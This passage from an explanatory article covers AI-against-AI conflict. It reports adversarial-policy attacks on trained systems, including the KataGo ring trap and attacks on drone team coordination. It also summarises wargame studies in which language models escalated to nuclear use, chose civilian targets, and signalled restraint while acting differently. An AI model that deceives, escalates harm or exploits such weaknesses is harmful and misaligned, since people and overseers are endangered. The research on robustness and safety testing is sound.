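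Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and they call a single fixed choice a pure strategy. Someone with the complete code of both systems can calculate the 60% chance of a loss but cannot say what will happen in the next encounter. Over 1,000 encounters, they can predict about 600 losses, give or take 30.

Being unpredictable can be a large advantage. In Fog of War chess, players cannot see most of the opponent's pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), which presents a program that plays the game better than any human, explains that an opponent who knows a player's pure strategy is effectively playing ordinary chess, with a full view of the board, and will win quickly. In one opening position, White gains almost a pawn on average by usually moving a knight and occasionally bringing out the queen, because Black has no reply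 that deals with both threats.

Language models may be poorly suited to acting randomly. According to *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models trained only to predict text are better at being random than models trained further to behave as their developers want.

Software can also be unpredictable by accident, because computers round numbers and the last digit of a long sum can depend on the order in which a chip adds it up. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) describes how these rounding errors make the output of language models unpredictable even when developers fix the random seed, the number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. In a chaotic exchange, tiny differences like these grow.

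### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Ratings, which people often use to predict matches, can mislead when systems beat each other in a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 70% of their matches, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Each wins half of its matches overall, so any rating based on results will rate all three equally and predict a 50% chance for every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

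Such cycles occur in real games, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) gives a way to count them. The method starts with a table that has the strategies along both sides, a 1 wherever the row beats the column, and a 0 elsewhere. When this table is cubed as a matrix, each number on the diagonal is the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles that pass through that strategy.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) examined nine games and found that they share the shape of a spinning top. Height is general strength, and width is the number of cycles at that strength, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, because there are few ways of playing almost perfectly and the weakest players lose to everyone. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi,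 or Chinese chess, between people. If combat software resembles these games, forecasts based on ratings are least reliable when both systems are of middling strength.

Cycles also affect training, because a system that trains only against its latest opponent can go in circles, learning to beat C after forgetting how to beat A. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that developers need a population of opponents, whose size depends on the game.

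The air war over Ukraine does not show a cycle so far, because each side has mainly responded to the other's speed by getting faster. It would become one if Ukraine's fast interceptors were too few or not maneuverable enough to stop large numbers of slow drones, but that is speculation.

Unlike chaos, a cycle doesn't prevent prediction if testers can run the two actual systems against each other. It misleads only those who test each system against something else and compare the scores. But a complete test of 20 versions of a drone against 20 versions of an interceptor requires 400 pairings, and the enemy will not make its 20 versions available for testing.

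### How much of this applies to weapons?

Most fielded weapons use a policy that is trained beforehand and stays fixed during an engagement, so the results about learning don't apply to a single fight between a drone and an interceptor.

Even when both policies are fixed, small differences can affect the outcome, though a short fight leaves little time for them to grow. If an error in the drone's position doubles every second, 10 centimetres become 3.2 metres after five seconds, which may be enough to turn a hit into a miss. The interceptor can cope because its camera keeps measuring and it only has to predict the next fraction of a second. A commander who wants to know before launch whether it will hit can't use those later measurements to correct the prediction.

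Small differences have more time to grow in longer exchanges between fixed systems. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) set up committees of five language-model agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. They removed all randomness from the software, so rerunning the same question gave an identical result. They made 19 variants of each question by rewording or reformatting it without changing the meaning. The committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds in almost all 12 scenarios, and the final recommendation often changed.

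When the agents gave their opinions once, without discussion, a change of wording was often less likely to flip the decision, so the feedback from discussion was making the decision more sensitive to wording. Letting the agents reread fewer earlier arguments slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where Shimao and colleagues tried it. That fits the finding that long memory makes learning unstable, although the mechanism is different. Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos, and the agents in their committees were working together, not in conflict.

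The learning models fit better between encounters because both sides update their software then. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post imagines a battlefield that becomes partly "a closed loop of learning between autonomous systems". At present, engineers are still part of that loop. If each side updates every two months, nine rounds of updates take a year and a half.

By then the game will have changed. The models hold payoffs fixed while the players learn, but a new engine or jamming device changes what every tactic is worth. The models also let each player see how all its options would have done, whereas an army sees mainly the results of what it tried. So none of the thresholds above can be used to predict whether a particular arms race will be chaotic. They do undermine the assumption that two sides who keep adapting will eventually settle into a stable pattern that planners can count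 on. Cyber conflict is probably closer to the models than drone warfare is, because a program can change its tactics without new hardware being built.

### Unpredictable drones in a reliable swarm

How predictable a system is also depends on whether one looks at the whole or its parts. Drone swarms can show emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between the drones and is hard to work out from the individual drones alone. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues that individual drones may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable, partly because an unpredictable swarm is harder to defend against.

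Suppose each of 100 drones chooses its own route at random and has a 30% chance of getting through. Nobody can predict which drones will get through, but the number that do will almost always be between 20 and 40. A commander who needs ten to arrive can therefore be very confident that enough will, but could not be confident that a single drone sent alone would arrive.

The calculation assumes that the drones succeed or fail independently. If all 100 run the same software and the defender finds a flaw in it, they may all fail together, and the swarm is then no more reliable than one drone. (It may still be predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates the two ideas by noting that a failure can itself be predictable, as with an interceptor that always misses in fog.)

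Trusilo thinks that critics who call individual drones unpredictable and supporters who call the swarm as a whole reliable can both be right. A commander cares how many drones reach the target, but someone who lives next to it cares where each of the others comes down.

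## How can an opponent make a well-trained system fail?

A test score is an average over the opponents the testers happened to use. Suppose an interceptor hits 95 drones out of 100, and the five it misses are the only ones that approach with a low sun behind them. An enemy who discovers this will attack that way every time, and the interceptor will hit nothing. Its worst case is therefore 0%, which can't be inferred from its 95% average.

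Training leaves weak spots because a policy learns from the situations it meets. If a situation never came up, the network was not trained to act sensibly in it, and its output can be almost anything. The worst of these situations rarely arise by chance, but an opponent can cause them on purpose and can use reinforcement learning to search for them. An adversarial policy is an opponent that has learned in this way to make one particular system fail.

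### A blocker that never stood up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play simple contact games. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Both had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, meaning against copies or older versions of the players. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker could observe the runner's actions but not the numbers inside its network.

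The original blocker won 47% of games, while the new one won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the runner by replacing what it observed of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blindfolded runner beat the new blocker in 99% of games, so the new blocker's wins had depended on the runner seeing it. The blindfold hurt the runner against the original blocker, to which it lost 78% of games. Odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

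The attack did not always work. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts, but against two others the attacker did worse than an ordinary wrestler. It also did much worse when the robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker controlled fewer of the numbers its opponent observed (15 instead of 24), but the two kinds of body also differ in other ways. If they are right, an interceptor that steers by a camera image may be easier to mislead than one that receives only a position and a speed.

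Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But a runner trained only against this blocker lost its ability to play against the original one. A newly trained attacker could also beat the retrained runner at least as often as before, this time by lying down and tripping it.

### How an attacker beat KataGo

The robots were not especially skilled, so they may have been easy targets. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) targets a much harder opponent, KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. Each step that extends the search is called a visit, and more visits per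 move make the program stronger.

Wang and colleagues had their attacker play against a frozen KataGo and learn only from its own moves, so that it would not just imitate KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

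They repeated the training against the repaired program. The second attacker, which used about 14% of KataGo's training compute, leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. More search lowered the attacker's win rate slowly. In 50-game matches, the attacker won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

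This attacker plays Go poorly but exploits one weakness in KataGo. It can beat KataGo, which is superhuman, yet amateurs can beat it. This cycle is surprising because Czarnecki and colleagues' work on game strategies suggested that such cycles become rare at high skill levels. A high rating against normal opponents therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will perform well against an unusual one.

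### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this kind of weakness and trained an attacker that beat each of them. Go should be a good place to repair it, because the rules never change, the attacker can only place stones, and an experienced player can teach a beginner to avoid the ring trap.

The simplest defence was to train KataGo on the trap, and from December 2022 its developers started a small share of its training games (0.08% at first) from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original attacker stopped winning, but a descendant of it, trained further against the December 2023 version of KataGo, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, 27% at 65,536. A different attacker, which used no ring, got KataGo to give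 away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits. The developers added examples of both attacks to the training games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues next tried an arms race as a defence. They trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. In each round, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained against. The ninth attacker still won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, which had played no part in the nine rounds and was trained with less than 5% as much compute as the final KataGo, won 81% at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the arms race gave some protection when KataGo searched deeply.

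Finally, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo's network builds up its reading of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges rings that stretch across the board. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a network that can relate any point to any other directly. It played at about the level of top professionals but lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. The researchers now suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since a program that meets only opponents like itself may never need to learn about rings. KataGo's developer, commenting on a copy of *Beyond the Board* posted on the forum LessWrong, noted that the attacks on the transformer and on the arms-race version both still relied on a ring.

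A later design looks more promising. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two types of network and cut the attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% over 720 games, all starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. But the attacker was Wang and colleagues' original one, which had never trained against the combined network. KataGo's practice defence also passed that kind of test, then failed against an attacker that had adapted.

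Each successful attack took a fraction of the computing power that went into KataGo. In the nine-round arms race, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage for now, but they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness.

### Measuring the worst case

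Exploitability is a measure of how much the best possible opponent gains against a fixed policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, let *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) be player 1's average score when player 1 uses policy *π*₁ and player 2 uses *π*₂. For a system that plays *π*₁ in the first seat and *π*₂ in the second, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the formula:

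exploitability = ½ × [max *J*(*π*₁′, *π*₂) − min *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂′)]

The maximum runs over every policy *π*₁′ that an opponent could use in the first seat, and the minimum over every policy *π*₂′ in the second. The formula divides by two because the opponent plays each seat half the time.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can choose paper every time. A player who chooses rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper earns that much on average against this mix. Exploitability is 0 at the game's equilibrium.

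An exact calculation has to cover every way the game can go. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that does this in 30 to 90 seconds for five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves, in which players face millions of situations they can tell apart. An exact calculation is not feasible for Go, which has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

For large games, researchers estimate exploitability by training an attacker. They freeze the policy being tested, which makes it part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) develops a general method for this. The attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might win more. Against a poker program that always calls, the paper's attacker found only 69% of the available winnings.

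A failed search for winning attacks is weak evidence that a system is safe. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against successive versions of a chess program. It learned to beat an early version but failed against every version with at least twice as much training. Stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, could still beat the program after that extra training, so winning lines existed that the attacker had missed. It probably missed them because it never won a game and so never received a score it could learn from.

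Exploitability can also be too blunt a measure. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play gets the same score as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how hard an exploit is to find, for instance by how much training the attacker needs. This is probably more useful for weapons, because nearly every weapon has some counter and the risk depends on whether an enemy can find it in time.

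### Do newer training methods close the gap?

More self-play does not reliably make a system harder to exploit. *Student of Games* (2021) notes that in games with hidden information, standard self-play does not guarantee that exploitability will fall as training continues. Some methods do have such guarantees in theory, for example those that train each new policy against a mixture of all the earlier ones. Rudolph and colleagues compared several of these with simpler methods over 7,000 training runs, using their exact calculations. The specialised methods did not outperform simple ones that adjust the policy directly towards higher scores, provided developers tuned the simple ones properly and encouraged enough randomness. One specialised method did reach unexploitable play in a hidden-information version of Hex, but only in some runs. They tested one variant of each approach on small games,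 and they caution that other variants or longer training might change the ranking.

Researchers have made progress on this problem in larger games but have not solved it. In the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies trained against a population of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained by a single-player method. An attacker still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tracked a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In a small three-player version, attackers won about 1 unit per round against an early version of the program and about 0.25 against later ones. Part of that drop could be because the attackers struggled to learn, as they did in chess.

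The average performance of AI systems has meanwhile kept improving quickly. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four graphics processors to play an online strategy game with hidden information. The program topped all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. KataGo had also beaten everyone it met under normal conditions, but it then lost to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

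### Attacks on a team's coordination

An opponent can also attack the information that lets a group of machines act together. Imani and Lan (2026) argue in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that an enemy's AI could interfere with what uncrewed aircraft observe, what they tell each other and what they learn about the results of their actions. Small disturbances could build up over successive decisions until the aircraft suddenly stop working together, even though none has visibly failed.

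For example, suppose a ship can stop up to four drones that arrive together, and six attack it. If all six agree on the target, at least two get through. If two of them wrongly conclude that the group has chosen another ship, only four arrive and the defences stop them all, even though every drone has flown perfectly and followed its rules.

Imani and Lan's position paper reports no battlefield case, but simulation experiments support parts of its argument. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a similar observation that simulated combat units often win by concentrating their fire on the weakest enemy, which they can do only if they agree on which enemy that is. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) shows that altering the messages that reach a single member can harm the whole team, and that the effect is greater in more complex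 environments.

A cooperating team can also fail without a skilled attacker. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that making one member of a team act at random could sharply raise the team's failure rate. An experiment that attacks one member therefore also needs to measure how often the team fails when that member simply breaks down.

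Military engineers already test for breakdowns and radio noise, but Imani and Lan argue that this is not enough because an adversary chooses which disturbance to cause and when. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares chosen and random disturbances to single players in simple card games, where an attacker removes some of a player's options. It reports that choosing which options to remove had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a small version of Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, and 4.8 times the effect in a much larger version. Longer training did not help the players recover.

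One possible remedy is to train team members with partners who behave differently from them. But a partner whose only aim is to make the team fail can refuse to cooperate, which teaches the others very little. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method designed to prevent this sabotage and reports policies that cope better with unfamiliar partners. An enemy who alters the team's messages is still harder to cope with than an unfamiliar partner.

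### Would a real enemy have enough access?

The main objection to applying these results to war is that the attackers had access to their opponents that an army usually lacks. The blocker practised for 20 million steps against the exact runner it would later face, and KataGo's attacker could run KataGo's network on any position. An army usually has no copy of the enemy's software and cannot replay a lost engagement to try a different move. Go also gives an attacker hundreds of moves in which to set a trap, whereas an interception may last five seconds.

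Attacks sometimes work on systems the attacker never trained against. Wang and colleagues took an attacker trained against KataGo and, without retraining it, played it against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker would have lost to most amateurs, and its look-ahead still treated its opponent as KataGo.

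People transferred the attack much better. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the attacker's games, learned the ring trap and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone else was running on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the trap against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. The attacker had found the weakness in KataGo, which anyone could download, and people then adapted the attack to FineArt, which nobody outside Tencent could inspect.

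All these programs learned Go in much the same way, which probably explains why they share the weakness. Weapons from different makers may have less in common, unless they rely on the same publicly available image-recognition networks. An enemy can also obtain the weapon itself, as Ukrainian investigators did with the Molniya drone from Zaporizhzhia. A side that launches drones in large numbers learns from which ones get through.

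An attacker may not need to practise on the exact target. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against a varied pool of flawed opponents and takes account of earlier hands against the same player. It is meant to recognise and exploit a weakness during a match.

Frequent updates may be the best protection against an enemy with limited access. After KataGo's practice defence, the original ring attacker won none of its 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. To recover, the attacker had to train against the newer versions for the equivalent of more than 1,150 days on one graphics processor, and it still won only 47% of games at 4,096 visits. An enemy without a copy of the update could not have done that training. But Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot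 introduce new faults. Frequent updates would deprive an attacker of a fixed target, but each would put a less-tested policy into service.

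## What do language models do when they command opposing sides?

Researchers have put language models in charge of whole countries, deciding whether to negotiate, threaten or attack. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which models ran eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days.

Eight language-model agents each ran a nation. Every day, each agent read an account of the situation, wrote down its private reasoning, and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. It could also send any number of messages. A separate language model then described the consequences, which all the agents read the next day. This feedback loop resembles the one between trading programs, except that the agents exchange text instead of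 prices.

One model played all eight nations in each simulation. Rivera and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that was not trained on people's ratings to be more helpful and less harmful. All five escalated in some form, and most did so even when the story began without a conflict. The nations built up their forces in response to each other, escalation came in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues' policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), advises policymakers to be cautious about using such models in military and foreign-policy decisions.

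Harm to civilians can also grow as a simulated crisis goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and all three models chose some civilian targets. Drinkall gave each possible strike a value for the civilian casualties it would cause, and the average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

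Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the practical concern is the advice AI systems give to the people deciding. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft to build Thunderforge, a system in which language-model agents help draft operational plans and test them in wargames, with human oversight. Rivera and colleagues warn that busy commanders may come to accept an agent's recommendations with little thought, leaving the agent effectively in charge.

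### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a defence scholar at King's College London, cut the number of countries to two and recorded far more about each decision. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

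On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its rival, and then forecast the rival's next action. Finally, it announced a signal of what it intended to do and chose its actual action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time and learned the other's signal and action only afterwards. The models could look back over the rival's last five turns, and they remembered serious deceptions for longer. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a plain-language account of the project, explains that the aim was to find out why the models acted as they did, as well as what they did.

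The models chose from a "ladder" of 30 actions that rose from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each rung a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

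Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side whose choice was replaced learned that it was an accident.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of four levels of the ladder. Each model has 14 games, because a game against itself counts once for each side.

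| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The second column slightly overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. The rungs at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, so a model that made such a threat without firing anything still counts as having passed 450. Payne mentions three threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

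Reports of the experiment use the figure of 95% differently. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for threats, while Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, uses it for games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne's paper reports that both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and that at least one side passed the tactical threshold in 95%.

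All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini that had a deadline. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario where the players were told that whichever side hesitated would face "total annihilation". In the other two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen 950, a final warning, and 725, a campaign of tactical strikes, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000, the top of the ladder. GPT-5.2's 14% in the last column therefore consists entirely of accidents, though they could happen only because its choices were already so high on the ladder.

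Accidents, in which the simulation's software overrode a model's choice and escalated further, occurred on 46 turns in 18 of the 21 games. Models were prompted to consider telling their rivals that an escalation had been unintended, but none did, and some planned to benefit from looking reckless. The rivals generally treated the accidents as deliberate. The effect is the same as that of the faulty sensors in the gain model, where each side responds to a stronger action than the other intended. Jacobs misreports the accidents as cases in which the models themselves chose to go further than their reasoning supported.

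### What happened when time ran out

Nine of the games had no deadline, only a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the player holding more territory would win, although 11 of them ended in an outright win, often well before the deadline. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six out of eight with one. Claude won six out of six without a deadline and two out of six with one. GPT-5.2's highest rung in a game was typically 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, when there was no deadline, and 900 when there was.

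In the open-ended games GPT-5.2 announced restraint and then acted with restraint. Its rivals learned that they could push it, and they did. Under a deadline, it kept to this pattern until it was about to lose. On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, which it was losing, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. (Whether such written reasons reflect what actually produced the choice is a separate question.)

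The other models did not predict this, although their forecasts were fairly accurate on average. Claude's were typically off by about 85 points on a ladder that runs to 1,000. On turn 11 of one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. Claude expected a nuclear test as a show of force, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won outright. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's habit of announcing more than it did. GPT-5.2 chose the nuclear campaign that the accident rule then turned into all-out war.

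Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have rated it the safest of the three models. Payne concludes that safety tests have to vary the time pressure as well as the opponent and the scenario.

The result rests on 12 games. If deadlines had made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins had been scattered among those games at random, there would have been about a 1 in 33 chance of all six being in deadline games. Something about the deadline games therefore probably mattered, but it may not have been the deadline, because each of those games also had its own story. According to one, a first strike was imminent. According to another, defeat would mean the end of the regime and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

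### Why no model ever backed down

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which the models chose 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

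The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Suppose Beta launches a full conventional assault, worth 80 on the ladder. If Alpha also chooses 80, the gap is zero and neither side gains ground. If Alpha returns to its starting line (0), it loses territory, and if it makes a small withdrawal (−25), it loses more. A concession gains ground only if the rival makes an even bigger one. Lower rungs save forces, since both sides lose more as the fighting intensifies, but the forces a side has left do not decide who wins. In several of the stories, the prompt also discouraged concessions by warning that the country would lose its allies or invite further challenges if it appeared weak.

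Payne's game scored territory as a zero-sum contest, but in a real crisis a concession can be worth making if it prevents a wider war. The lack of concessions in the game is therefore weak evidence of how the models would behave if both sides could gain from peace.

The course of a crisis depended on which models were playing as well as on the rules. In one scenario, about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats to destroy cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a homeland base in a game that lasted 19 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, so GPT-5.2's behaviour against itself was a poor guide to how it would fare against Claude.

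Threats usually failed to calm a crisis. The rival stepped down after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. The models also issued 285 explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and 27% of these led the rival to step down on the next turn. Payne thinks the results challenge the idea that credible threats keep the peace. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible but still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

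### Changing one rule at a time

A much simpler game can isolate causes that Payne's scenarios mix together. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two copies of a model chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked attacking while the other did nothing as the best outcome, followed by peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) played 20 games under each of four sets of conditions, for a total of 320 games.

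| Conditions | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with three agents | 81.3% |
| The same as the first, but agents know there are 10 periods | 100% |
| The same as the first, but agents can send public messages | 42.5% |

Every game could last up to 10 periods, so the third row differs from the first only in what the agents knew. There is a standard argument for why knowing the length should matter. In the last period, attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both sides should attack. But if war is certain in period 10, holding back in period 9 brings no lasting peace, so both should attack then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The models often wrote out this argument before attacking. Claude Sonnet, which started no wars in the 20 games of unknown length, went to war in all 20 games of known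 length.

This supports Payne's view that a known end can by itself make models more aggressive, though the timing differed. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back until it was about to lose, then struck, while 60 of Chupilkin's 80 wars with a known end began in the first period.

Messages reduced war in Chupilkin's games even though they were not binding. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round ahead, which would remove the fear of surprise. GPT-5 Mini mostly repeated a promise to do nothing and asked the other side to do the same, and its rate of war fell by 45 percentage points. In Payne's tournament, the models could have sent a reassuring message after every accident but never did. They made their public statements in a contest that only one side could win, whereas Chupilkin's agents both preferred peace to mutual attack.

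Chupilkin's game provides less evidence of how models react to each other than its war totals suggest. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars started in the first period, before either agent had seen the other act, so they reflect what a model assumes about an unknown opponent. Adding a third agent made war more likely for all four models, but most of the 65 wars in those games also started immediately, and 33 of them began with all three agents attacking at once.

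Claude and GPT models also behaved differently from one study to the other. Payne calls Claude a "calculating hawk" and describes GPT-5.2 as passive when it had no deadline. In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 went to war 96% of the time and Claude Sonnet 32.5%. The two studies used different model versions and different games.

### Randomness and instructions

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players commanded two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes models to escalate. One way to look for the cause is to change the model's settings while keeping the wargame the same.

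Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera and colleagues' 14-day simulation with one small model, Mistral-7B, playing all eight nations. They changed the model's randomness setting and a few lines of the prompt, both of which any user can adjust.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely words. A word with probability *p* at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*. Suppose a single word decides between a peaceful action and a violent one, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 0.81 to 0.01, so the probability of the violent action falls to about 1.2%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost never chooses the violent action.

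Elbaum and Panter scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score per nation by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. At the original temperature, asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, to 2.76. Each change reduced violent escalation by more than 80%. The new prompt also eliminated nuclear actions, though there had been only about six across ten simulations. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation had little effect.

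From this they conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The experiment does show that much of the escalation in this wargame was easy to remove, and it suggests that some of it came from unlikely choices picked at random. But lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely action more often, even if that action is violent. If the violent action in the example had a probability of 60%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise it to about 69%, and near zero the model would choose violence almost every time.

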